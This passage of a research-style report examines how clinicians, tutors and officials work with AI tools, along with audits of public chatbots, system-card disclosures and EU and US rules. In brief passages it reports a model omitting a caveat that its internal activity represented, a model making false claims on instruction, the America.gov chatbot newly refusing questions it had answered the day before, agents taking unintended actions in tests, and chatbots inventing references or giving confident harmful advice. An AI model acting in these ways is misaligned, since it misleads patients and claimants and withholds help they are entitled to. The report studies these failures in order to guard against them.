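The benefit depended on persuading clinicians to respond to the alerts. In the first month, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the comparison group, where the tool ran but nobody saw its alerts. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how their record compared with their colleagues'. The share fell to 20% but stayed at 40% in the comparison group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% afterwards.

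A more rigorous trial tested whether patients got better. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the Gates Foundation funded the trial and the health organization PATH sponsored it. Several of the researchers work for Penda.

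Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may therefore have helped a little or not at all. Expert reviewers found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group, so the university's headline is fair but incomplete.

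The trial may understate the benefit. It began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from the tool. Treatment failures were also rarer than expected, which made a small effect hard to detect.

A panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts and judged 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28.4%.

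Doctors in the Pakistani trial showed automation bias, losing accuracy because they accepted bad advice. At Penda, the main problem was instead that clinicians did not act on good advice. The earlier Penda study describes a baby with a fever and low oxygen who died after the model had raised several red alerts recommending reassessment and oxygen. The display was unreliable at that stage, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts.

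### Suggestions on request

The tool Tutor CoPilot leaves even more to the professional. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) at Stanford University tested it with FEV Tutor, a company whose tutors teach by online chat. Students never interact with the model directly. When a student makes a mistake, the tutor can press a button to see three suggested replies, then use one, edit it, ask for others or ignore them all.

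The trial ran for seven weeks in spring 2024, with 783 tutors and 1,013 students from a school district in the southern United States. The company randomly gave half of the tutors access to the tool. Their students were 4 percentage points more likely to pass the short test at the end of a lesson. For students of lower-rated tutors, the gain was up to 9 points. The tutors with access also asked more probing questions and gave less generic praise. The tool costs about $20 a year per tutor.

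Tutors did not use the tool much. The researchers recorded a little over 2,000 clicks in 2,014 sessions, or about one per session, and some of those came from tutors looking through alternative suggestions. The researchers had planned to measure results on an end-of-year mathematics test, but students kept moving between tutors with and without the tool, so the researchers used the lesson tests instead. They estimate that a full year with the tool might raise scores on the year-end test by 0.024 standard deviations, which is very small.

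| | LearnLM with Eedi | Penda's AI Consult | Tutor CoPilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | The model | The clinician | The tutor |
| When the model's output appears | Every message | When it finds a problem | When the tutor asks |
| If the professional pays no attention | The model's error reaches the student | The clinician's error reaches the patient | The tutor's own reply reaches the student |
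| Who ran or funded the research | Google and Eedi | Penda and OpenAI; later the Gates Foundation | Stanford, with FEV Tutor |

The third row is the most important for safety. When a model drafts and a professional approves, a lapse of attention lets the model's errors through. In the other two arrangements, a lapse leaves the professional's own work as it would have been without AI. A model that is often wrong is therefore much less dangerous when it comments on a professional's work than when it writes the draft. Its comments can still do harm, because a clinician may follow a bad alert, and frequent false alarms teach people to ignore correct ones.

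But commenting is not always the better choice. If professionals make more mistakes than the model does, as Penda's clinical officers might on some conditions, leaving their work as the default preserves those mistakes. Having the model draft also saves professionals writing, which is often why an organization wants a model. None of these trials compared commenting with drafting using the same model and task.

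### How many errors get past the reviewer

Suppose a model drafts answers and a professional checks them all. If e is the share of wrong drafts and c is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, the share of errors that remain is

e × (1 − c).

If 5% of drafts are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of those, 2% are still wrong after checking. If a better model gets only 1% of drafts wrong, but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 30% of those, 0.7% are still wrong. The table shows both cases for 10,000 drafts, with two minutes of checking per draft.

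| | 5% of drafts wrong | 1% of drafts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the drafts | 500 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 300 | 30 |
| Errors that remain | 200 | 70 |
| Checking time per error caught | 67 minutes | 11 hours |

Total harm falls by almost two-thirds if the errors are equally serious, even though reviewers are only half as likely to catch each one. An organization that worries only about inattentive reviewers could therefore wrongly reject the better model.

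The gain is not guaranteed. If the new model's error rate were 3% instead of 1%, the relaxed reviewer would miss 210 errors, slightly more than before. The office might also use the better model for three times as many decisions, which would raise the number of missed errors from 70 to 210.

Reviewers can also change right answers to wrong ones. Suppose the reviewer wrongly changes 0.5% of the better model's 9,900 right drafts. The review then adds about 50 errors and removes only 30, so the office would do better without it. With the weaker model, a reviewer who made wrong changes at the same rate would add about 48 errors but remove 300. The same reviewer can therefore clearly improve results with a weak model and worsen them with a strong one, which may help to explain why combinations did worse in the experiments where the AI was stronger.

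The catch rates in this example are invented. The 60% is close to the 62% of affected cases that the Pakistani doctors probably got right, but none of the trials varied the error rate to see whether reviewers check less carefully when errors become rare. An organization could measure its own catch rate by adding drafts with known errors to its reviewers' work, as the Pakistani trial did, and removing any the reviewers miss before they reach a patient or claimant.

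It could also make errors more common in the drafts that a reviewer sees. In the earlier example of an assessor, 20% of all the model's answers were wrong, but about 45% of those the assessor picked out for checking were wrong. A reviewer who finds errors in almost half the drafts has a reason to keep looking, and doesn't spend hours on drafts that are probably right. However, the number of errors left in the unchecked drafts then depends entirely on the assessor.

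### Checking time and loss of skill

The evidence is mixed on how much time careful checking takes. In the earlier Penda study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without. The tool prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits, so clinicians spent roughly 48 extra minutes for each treatment error prevented, although the tool also prevented other kinds of error in that time. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. That trial added no incentives to use the tool, so clinicians may have spent less time on the alerts because they acted on fewer of them.

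Eedi's tutors had the opposite experience. When asked about LearnLM's most useful feature, 82.4% chose the ability to support several students at once. The trial could not measure this properly because tutors switched between writing and checking during the same lesson. A tutor who supervises more conversations also has less time to read each draft, and a school that uses the time saved to employ fewer tutors may lose some of the checking that made the model acceptable.

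Professionals who rely on a model for a long time may lose the ability to judge it. Agweyu and colleagues warn that sustained reliance could erode clinicians' skills, and cite an observational study that raised the same concern about doctors who perform colonoscopies. The Turkish students who practised with a plain chatbot did worse without it, but unlike these clinicians, they were learning the material for the first time.

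Some evidence suggests that professionals learn from working with these tools. Among Penda clinicians who could see the model's alerts, the share of visits in which its first comment was a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the study. The share stayed at 45–50% among clinicians who could not see them. Those who saw the alerts seem to have learned to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out. Three of the five Eedi tutors interviewed said they had learned from supervising LearnLM, for example to ask how a student reached an answer instead of diagnosing the misconception themselves.

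The professionals still had the tool when they made these gains, so the gains don't show how well they would work without it. That may depend on whether the professional or the model goes first. Penda's clinicians have to reach their own decision before the model comments on it, so they keep practising. A tutor who approves drafts all day practises judging replies but gets less practice at writing them.

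Penda's silent mode offers a simple way to check whether clinicians are losing skills. A clinic could hide the alerts on a few randomly chosen days while the model keeps recording them. If the number recorded on such days rose from one year to the next, clinicians would probably be losing skills. The clinic should still show alerts about immediate danger to a patient.

### Caseworkers and other officials

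All the trials described here took place in medicine or education. None involved caseworkers, so any lesson for a benefits office, or elsewhere in public administration, is a guess based on other kinds of work.

An office that lets a model draft its decision letters would be using the LearnLM arrangement without its advantages. Eedi's tutors could see the question and knew the right answer. A caseworker may have to read the claimant's file and find the current rule before knowing whether a draft is right, and a daily target is a good reason to skip those steps. The claimant is also less likely than a student to notice an error or to get another chance at the question a minute later.

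The Penda arrangement looks safer for such decisions. The caseworker would decide first, and the model would comment only if it found a mistake, such as an overlooked payslip or the use of last year's income limit. Penda's experience suggests that the office would also have to track which alerts caseworkers ignored and find out why. Some of those alerts would be wrong, and the office would need to fix them before it could reasonably ask caseworkers to heed the rest.

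An office could use closed cases to compare both arrangements without putting any claimant at risk. It would randomly assign caseworkers to approve drafts, decide with alerts, or work alone, and then count the errors that remained, the correct decisions they changed to wrong ones, and the minutes they took. Claims that succeeded on appeal would be especially good test cases, because an official decided most of them wrongly the first time.

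## Audits of public chatbots and records of failures

No caseworkers took part in the trials with professionals, but anyone can test a chatbot that a government or company has opened to the public. In an audit, outsiders choose a set of questions, put them to systems people already use, and grade the replies. They don't need the supplier's permission and can start the day a system launches.

Auditors can prove that a failure occurs, but they can't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use, because they choose the questions. They also can't tell who it harms, because nobody acts on the replies. Suppose a chatbot gives bad replies to half of the auditors' hard questions about diets and to 1% of all other questions. If hard diet questions make up 2% of what people ask, about 2% of all replies are bad. If they make up 40%, about 21% are bad.

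### Questions about British public services

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 models answer questions about benefits, tax, immigration and other public services. The Open Data Institute, a research organization in London, published it in February. The researchers collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the British government's website, and had a language model write 22,066 pairs of questions and correct answers from them. The language model wrote as people of different ages, incomes and regions, in a style based on real posts in online forums. The first tests used 7,355 of the pairs for seven models and a sample of 500 for four ChatGPT models. All the models answered from memory, without a search engine.

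One program split each reply into separate claims, and another checked the claims against the expected answer. If P is the share of claims that the expected answer supports, and R is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the expected answer (counted as 1 if it is higher), the score is

2 × P × R / (P + R).

If the expected answer has five facts and a reply contains eight claims, four of them supported, precision (P) is 0.5, recall (R) is 0.8 and the score is 0.62. The table shows some of the results when the models were given no example answers.

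| Model | Median score | Mean score | Standard deviation | Abstained | Extra claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.7% | 8.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

ChatGPT 5.2 had a higher median than Claude 4.5 Haiku but a lower mean. At least three-quarters of ChatGPT's replies scored about 0.86 or more, so a minority of very low scores must have pulled its mean down. Given its mean and standard deviation, up to 14% of its replies could have scored zero, compared with at most 4% of Haiku's. A benefits office might therefore prefer Haiku, even though Haiku's typical reply scored slightly lower. A reply that scored zero wasn't necessarily wrong, since it could have been correct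 about something the expected answer left out.

The models abstained on between 0% and 1.4% of the questions. The program that counted abstentions misclassified about one valid answer in 150 as an abstention, and only Kimi K2's rate was clearly higher than this error would produce. Every question had an answer on gov.uk, so an ideal model would never have abstained, and the low rates are a fault only because some of the answers were wrong. ChatGPT 5.2 abstained on one question in 500, while as many as 70 of its replies may have contained nothing from the expected answer.

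The scores may overstate the quality of long replies. Haiku could reach its mean score only if at least 77% of its claims counted as supported. The expected answers average about 500 characters, too short to contain that many separate facts, so either Haiku repeated itself or the program that checked the claims was lenient. Majithia and colleagues compared a sample of the program's verdicts with human judgements and found only minor differences.

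The Open Data Institute concludes that smaller models often did about as well as larger ones at lower cost. The two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, scored almost equally, which supports this conclusion. However, the smaller one also checked the claims and may have favoured its own replies. The study gives little support to the idea that reliability falls as models get larger, or that a public body should buy the largest model available.

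The researchers also showed the models three example answers. Six models then made fewer claims, and the mean scores of five of those fell, in two cases by 0.01 or less. The institute says that accuracy fell when models were forced to be more concise, although the researchers had only shown them examples. It suggests that the shorter replies gave less priority to official information than to other sources, but the experiment did not test this.

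The institute's examples of wrong answers call for different remedies. Llama 3.1 8B stated that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, an error that could lead a parent to spend money unnecessarily. Giving the model the relevant gov.uk page or adding a selector that withholds doubtful answers might have prevented this. Neither would have been enough for Qwen3-32B's advice to a small charity about its tax deadline. The deadline depends on the charity's legal form, which the model did not ask about, so the model needed training to notice missing information.

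For questions like these, the Open Data Institute says that "no advice is better than bad advice". This is true if the person then looks at gov.uk or calls an adviser, but less clearly true if they give up and never claim a benefit.

### America.gov

The White House launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026 and promised "simple answers only from official government sources". Gounder, a physician and medical correspondent for CBS News, asked it 37 questions in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026). She asked about the hepatitis B vaccine for newborns three times, and the chatbot gave a wrong answer each time and never mentioned a relevant court order. It tends to rely on the newest official page.

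One doctor's 37 questions can't establish an error rate, but several of the proposed safeguards would have missed this failure. A check for disagreement between repeated answers would have found nothing, because the chatbot was wrong every time. Training it to abstain when it lacks an answer might not have helped either, since it had an official page to rely on. A faithful summary of an official page is still wrong if the page is wrong or a court has overruled it.

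A search program could have looked for court orders and older guidance as well as the newest page, and the chatbot could have told the user that they conflicted. This would be difficult with current models, which did worse on conflicting evidence than on any other problem type in the AgentAbstain tests. Someone would also have to decide which source takes precedence. The chatbot's health answers cite agencies under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, and better training cannot settle whether those agencies or their critics are right about vaccines.

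Other early tests were about politics. According to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*, the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that on its first day the chatbot generally gave answers backed by government records, even when they contradicted the president. One answer stated that official assessments had not found enough fraud to change the result of the 2020 election. On 30 September, the chatbot's response to the same question was that it did not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections".

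The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* found the same change on a question about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Asked how many people would lose cover under a new law, the chatbot first cited an official estimate that 10.4 million people would lose health insurance by 2034. The next day it declined to estimate how legislation would change benefits. The magazine is openly hostile to the administration, and its headline presents the reprogramming as a fact, but The Straits Times says it was unclear whether officials had changed the settings. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information.

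These replies are refusals rather than abstentions, because the chatbot had answered the same questions a day earlier. An auditor who counted every "I do not provide" as a sign of caution would conclude that the chatbot had become more reliable, but a person on Medicaid would find it less useful. Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Trump's New America.gov AI Chatbot Say About His Claims* reports that in CNN's tests the chatbot also declined some questions that needed information from outside the federal government, which is a sensible limit for such a tool. CNN also found some of the chatbot's evidence outdated or incomplete.

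*Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the chatbot answered some users and refused others. On 30 September, a CNN reporter found that it would no longer say whether Trump had inherited the worst inflation in history, but The Straits Times reported that it rejected a similar claim that day. Because such a system can change from one day to the next, auditors should record the time and exact wording of each question and repeat the audit regularly.

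### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology, found that it gave advice that would break the law if followed. It said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The city kept the chatbot online and continued to warn users that it could be wrong. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said that he would shut it down.

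Like other standing disclaimers, the city's warning did not help a café owner decide which answers to doubt. Her workers would never see the warning, though they would lose money if she kept part of their tips.

Testing before launch would probably have caught these errors, since the reporters found them by asking about well-known city laws. The city's lawyers could have written a few hundred such questions and limited the chatbot to the subjects it handled well, as in the approved range described earlier. On other subjects, the chatbot could have shown a link to the relevant rule. Connecting the chatbot to official pages would have helped only if its search found the right page and the model followed it.

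### Health questions chosen to be difficult

Tiller and colleagues audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok in February 2025 and published the results in BMJ Open in April 2026. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, they asked each chatbot 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They counted a reply as problematic if a layperson who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly receive ineffective treatment or come to harm.

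HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) reports that two experts rated 49.6% of the chatbots' replies as problematic, including 19.6% as highly problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance.

The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or unsafe advice, an approach that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) says they called an "adversarial framework". They acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. The audit shows how the chatbots respond to someone who already half believes a myth, but the 49.6% is not an estimate of how often the chatbots mislead ordinary patients.

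The chatbots refused to answer only two of the 250 questions. Both refusals came from Meta AI, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments, so it may have declined because the subjects were sensitive rather than because it lacked an answer. BMJ Group says the chatbots consistently sounded certain and gave few caveats.

Of the 49 highly problematic replies, 40 were to open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, and nine were to closed questions, which often had a single correct answer. Most of the training experiments and benchmarks described earlier use short answers that a program can mark, so a chatbot could do well on them and still give highly problematic replies to open-ended questions. Training a model to say "I don't know" would address only part of the problem, because the model also needs to reject the assumption when a question presupposes that an unproven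 treatment works.

The release's figure of 29 highly problematic replies out of 50 for Grok looks wrong, and probably includes the somewhat problematic replies as well. It would be nearly three times the average for the five chatbots. But HealthDay reports only a modest excess for Grok, which would mean about 15 such replies, and no significant difference in quality between the chatbots overall.

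### Newer chatbots and a human comparison

*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested newer chatbots on a wrist injury and reported milder problems than the BMJ Open audit. Eight of 44 replies contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, four from Microsoft's Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. The auditors judged none of these potentially harmful and found no errors from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. But each chatbot gave only 11 replies, and one that is wrong 20% of the time would have about a 9% chance of making no errors in that many. The difference between the audits could come from better models, an easier subject or questions that were less leading.

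Chatbots can also fail to cite real sources. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions about this skin condition. The other two models always gave references, but 10% to 58% of DeepSeek's and 18% to 50% of ChatGPT's were invented. A reader might take the longer reference lists as a sign of quality, although giving no reference was safer than inventing one. Invented references are among the easiest failures to prevent, since a program can look up each reference before the user sees it. This check would not show whether a real article supports the claim.

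Audits seldom compare chatbots' answers with people's answers to the same questions. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* does so for questions about weight-loss operations. Reviewers marked 17.3% of the human experts' answers as incorrect and 5.4% of the chatbots', even though the chatbots included models as old as ChatGPT-3.5. They considered 9.8% of the experts' answers potentially harmful or misleading, compared with about 2.7% of the chatbots'. Experts may take less care with a questionnaire than with a patient. Even so, before a hospital rejects a chatbot because 5% of its answers are wrong, it should find out what its patients would rely on instead.

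Refusal rates also vary between companies. When researchers asked public chatbots to produce health disinformation, some refused every time and others often complied, according to *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*.

### False claims in medical records

Doctors increasingly use models to summarize records, which may already contain errors. In a study published in The Lancet Digital Health in 2026, Omar and colleagues tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts containing false medical claims. The University of Nebraska Medical Center says the 20 included both general-purpose models and models trained for medicine. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* describes the three kinds of text used: forum and social media posts, real hospital discharge notes into which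 the researchers had inserted one false recommendation, and 300 invented cases that physicians had checked.

The models accepted the false claims about 9% of the time in casual posts and 46% in the discharge notes. Eyal Klang, one of the researchers, concludes that for these models "what matters is less whether a claim is correct than how it is written". The comparison doesn't fully establish this, because the claims differed as well as the style. The training text may contain a refutation of a social media myth, but not of a recommendation invented for one discharge note. To isolate the effect of style, researchers would have to put the same claim into both kinds of text. The team did find that models were more likely to accept a claim presented as the view of an authority, which supports Klang's explanation.

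Larger models tended to accept fewer false claims, with exceptions. This is another result that contradicts a general decline in reliability with size.

Telling a model to answer only from the supplied document would not prevent this failure and might encourage it, because the document contains the false recommendation. An assessor that rates only the difficulty of a question could also miss it, since summarizing a page is easy. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, Girish Nadkarni, another of the researchers, calls for built-in safeguards that check medical claims before a system presents them as fact. A program could compare each drug and dose with a hospital's approved list. It would catch a dose wrong for everyone more easily than one wrong only for a particular patient, so a clinician would still have to read the note.

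### What an audit of school tools would need

None of these audits covers software that schools use for tutoring or grading. The evidence on education described earlier comes from trials of particular tutors and a test of table-making, so it doesn't show how often products already in classrooms give pupils wrong explanations or unfair marks.

An auditor could test a grading tool by submitting the same essay several times and comparing the marks. Changing only the pupil's name would show whether the name affects the mark, and adding a factual error would show whether the tool detects it. For a tutoring tool, the auditor would have to continue the conversation after the first reply, making typical mistakes and repeatedly asking for the answer. Teachers could then assess whether the hints were accurate and whether the tool gave away the solution. Measuring learning would also require a later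 test without AI, as in the Turkish experiment.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Some errors get past the professionals responsible for catching them. In 2025 the Australian government published a report by the consultancy Deloitte, which it had paid about A$440,000 to review the system that automates penalties for jobseekers who fail to meet the conditions of their benefits. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that do not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the team had used GPT-4o. Deloitte did not say that the model had caused the errors, and the department that commissioned the report said that the recommendations had not changed.

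Requiring human review would not have prevented the failure, because a person was already supposed to check this work. A reviewer who reads only for sense will pass a plausible reference, since they can't tell from the wording that the book does not exist. Phrases expressing doubt would not have helped the department much either, because consultants can delete them before delivering a report.

Checking every reference and quotation against its source before delivery would have caught these errors, whether a person or a model made them. A contract could require the consultancy to supply a copy of each cited page, which would also help the department check whether the page supports the argument. If the first version had disclosed the use of AI, the department might have looked more closely, but it would not have known which references to doubt.

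## What developers have adopted and regulators require

A department can write stricter checks into its next contract with a consultancy, but most people who use a general-purpose model have no such contract. They depend on whatever safeguards the developer chose to build or the law requires.

### What companies publish about errors

A clinic choosing between models needs to know how often each one answers correctly, answers incorrectly and abstains. Developers test their own models and publish the results in documents called system cards or model cards. The results below are self-reported unless they come from a named outside tester.

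Anthropic publishes roughly the breakdown the clinic needs. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, sorts responses to the public AA-Omniscience questions into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error.

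The two models have the same score, but a hospital might not consider them equal. If a new model gives three more right answers and three more wrong ones per 100 questions, the net score does not change. With the 19-point penalty for each wrong answer from the earlier drug-dose example, the total would fall by 54 points. Anthropic publishes the three rates separately, so a hospital can apply its own penalty.

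Anthropic's figure would be 57 on Artificial Analysis' scale, where Fable 5.1 scores 46. The two tests used different questions, and public questions can end up in training text, so buyers should not treat the scores as interchangeable.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic card from April 2026, gives similar figures for Claude Mythos Preview. On a test of factual knowledge in several languages, the model was unsure on 55.2% of questions and wrong on 12.1%. If it got the rest right, its selective error was 27%. The summary calls the model well calibrated, but frequent abstention does not show that it is.

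OpenAI also published abstention rates in its GPT-5 system card, from which Kalai and colleagues took their comparison of o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini. However, the hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has none. For that section, OpenAI used conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model, and measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the reported one.

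Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the absolute rates don't reflect normal use, because it chose conversations in which models were prone to hallucinate. The Next Web (2026) reports that Astra's hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. Neither OpenAI's results nor this figure shows whether Astra knew more, abstained more or made fewer claims.

In another test, which comes closer to measuring abstention, OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally require a search but made the search tool unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol failed ten times as often as Astra to mention that the tool was unavailable. A caseworker who learns that the search failed can look up the rule, so this improvement would be useful if it carries over to a benefits office's own software.

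Google appears to publish less. Mashable criticized the company for leaving hallucination data out of its Gemini system cards, and a Google spokesperson replied that improving factuality was an ongoing scientific effort. Yet Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have the two lowest hallucination rates in Artificial Analysis's current ranking. A company can therefore build a model that seldom guesses but publish little about it, leaving buyers to depend on outside tests.

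Kalai and colleagues wanted the main benchmarks to penalize wrong answers. Anthropic, a large developer, reports results on AA-Omniscience, which penalizes guessing, but as an additional test in a section on honesty, separate from its results for programming, science and professional work. Practice may change quickly, since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, two months after their predecessors.

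### Uncertainty in guidelines and products

Developers also write down how their models should behave. OpenAI's guidelines, the Model Spec, state that indicating uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than confidently giving information that may be wrong. OpenAI says it trains Astra on many examples of how to apply the Model Spec's principles. Anthropic trains its models towards the values in a document called Claude's constitution, in which it asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty and express no more confidence than it has.

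A written principle does not guarantee that a model will follow it. Anthropic used a program to interpret Mythos 5.1's internal activity in transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. In some cases, the internal activity seemed to represent a caveat as important, but the model's response left it out. These transcripts were not a random sample, so they don't show how often this happens. They suggest that a model can leave out a doubt that a patient needs to hear about, even when its internal activity represents that doubt.

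A customer's instructions can also undo some of the developer's training. On a test of whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than other recent Claude models. It was more willing to follow instructions to make false claims when it judged that they would do little harm.

Both companies test their models on health but publish little that separates wrong answers from abstentions. OpenAI uses HealthBench and a version of it for clinicians' work, in which a grader checks replies against lists of criteria. On the clinicians' version, Astra scored 64.7 and Sol 60.5 after an adjustment for length. Long replies can satisfy more criteria, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Without this deduction, Astra would have scored 68.2.

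The deduction is sensible because, as Steyvers and colleagues found, people trust longer explanations more but don't judge them any better. But a hospital can't tell from a total score whether the lost points came from dangerous advice or harmless omissions. OpenAI also corrected Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the test. The company disclosed the mistake, but it is still a reason to want outside checks.

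In education, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all introduced modes in 2025 that lead students towards an answer with questions and hints. These modes resemble the tutor in the Turkish experiment, except that students can switch OpenAI's study mode off. OpenAI also sets stricter limits for users it believes to be under 18, but these cover subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and age-restricted goods, rather than mistakes in schoolwork.

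Government products differ from general-purpose versions mainly in security and in what they will discuss. Anthropic says its Claude Gov models, built for US national security agencies, refuse less often when handling classified material. That makes them more useful to an intelligence analyst but does not help a caseworker tell when a model lacks an answer.

OpenAI builds human checking into its agents through a confirmation policy, which lists when an agent must pause for the user's approval, such as before some purchases or messages. In tests designed to provoke mistakes, the policy reduced the share of runs in which Sol, the weaker model, did something unintended from 18.8% to 8.0%. For Astra, the share fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. These figures come from simulated workplaces and do not measure how carefully a busy official would read the approval requests.

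### From refusals to partial answers

OpenAI previously trained its models to either comply or refuse, depending on the request. With GPT-5 in 2025, it moved towards what it calls safe completions, where training rewards the most helpful reply that its safety rules allow. If someone asks how to get opioids with a false prescription, the model might now decline to help with the forgery but explain how to seek treatment for pain.

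This can reduce unnecessary refusals. According to OpenAI, Astra handled harmful requests more safely than Sol and was less likely to refuse harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely refused benign requests.

OpenAI's safe-completion training does little about gaps in a model's knowledge. The company's main measure is the share of replies that its safety policies permit, so a model could score perfectly and still guess every time it lacked a fact. Training on harmful requests also gives the model little practice at recognizing when it lacks a fact.

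Partial answers could make abstention harder to notice. If a reply gives general advice but omits a drug dose, the model might be withholding the dose because it is dangerous, or it might lack the information. A nurse would react differently in each case, so the reply should include the reason for the omission.

### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is binding law, but its main duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most of the uses discussed here. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

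| | Examples of high-risk uses | Examples usually outside the high-risk class |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Diagnostic software that counts as a medical device and needs outside approval; triage of emergency patients | A general chatbot that its provider does not offer for medical purposes |
| Education | Deciding admissions; marking work; detecting cheating in exams | Drafting quiz questions for a teacher |
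| Public administration | Assessing who qualifies for essential benefits, or whether to reduce or withdraw them | Sorting incoming letters by subject |

Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, not on how people use it. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A patient with a headache may still use a chatbot for these purposes, as the participants in the Oxford trial did, without the high-risk rules applying. But a benefits office that adapts a general chatbot to judge claims can take on a provider's legal duties.

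Article 13 requires providers to give the organization using a system clear instructions. These must include the system's accuracy, the known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect it and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance over the system's lifetime, but sets no minimum score.

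In the first section's example of a clinic with two equally accurate models, the first model's provider would have to report the known problem with children's doses. The second model's errors follow no pattern, so its provider could declare 90% accuracy and have no particular weakness to report. Neither provider would have to publish an abstention rate or supply an assessor that forecasts errors.

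Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Where appropriate, they must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These provisions require much more than naming someone as the overseer. An office that gave a caseworker thirty seconds per claim would struggle to argue that she had the necessary support. But the Act does not set a share of errors that the caseworker must catch, and awareness may not be enough. Even the doctors trained in AI in the Pakistani trial lost accuracy when the advice was wrong.

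### American rules for agencies and clinical software

The US Office of Management and Budget, which directs how federal agencies manage their work, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" uses, in which an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision with a serious effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services. Decisions about federal benefits and medical treatment can qualify. An agency cannot exempt a use from the requirements just by having an official review and sign each decision.

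For these uses, agencies must test a system before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. If an agency lacks access to the model's internals, it can test the system by sending queries and examining the answers. Agencies had a year to comply. They must stop using systems that do not meet the requirements, unless their chief AI officers grant waivers.

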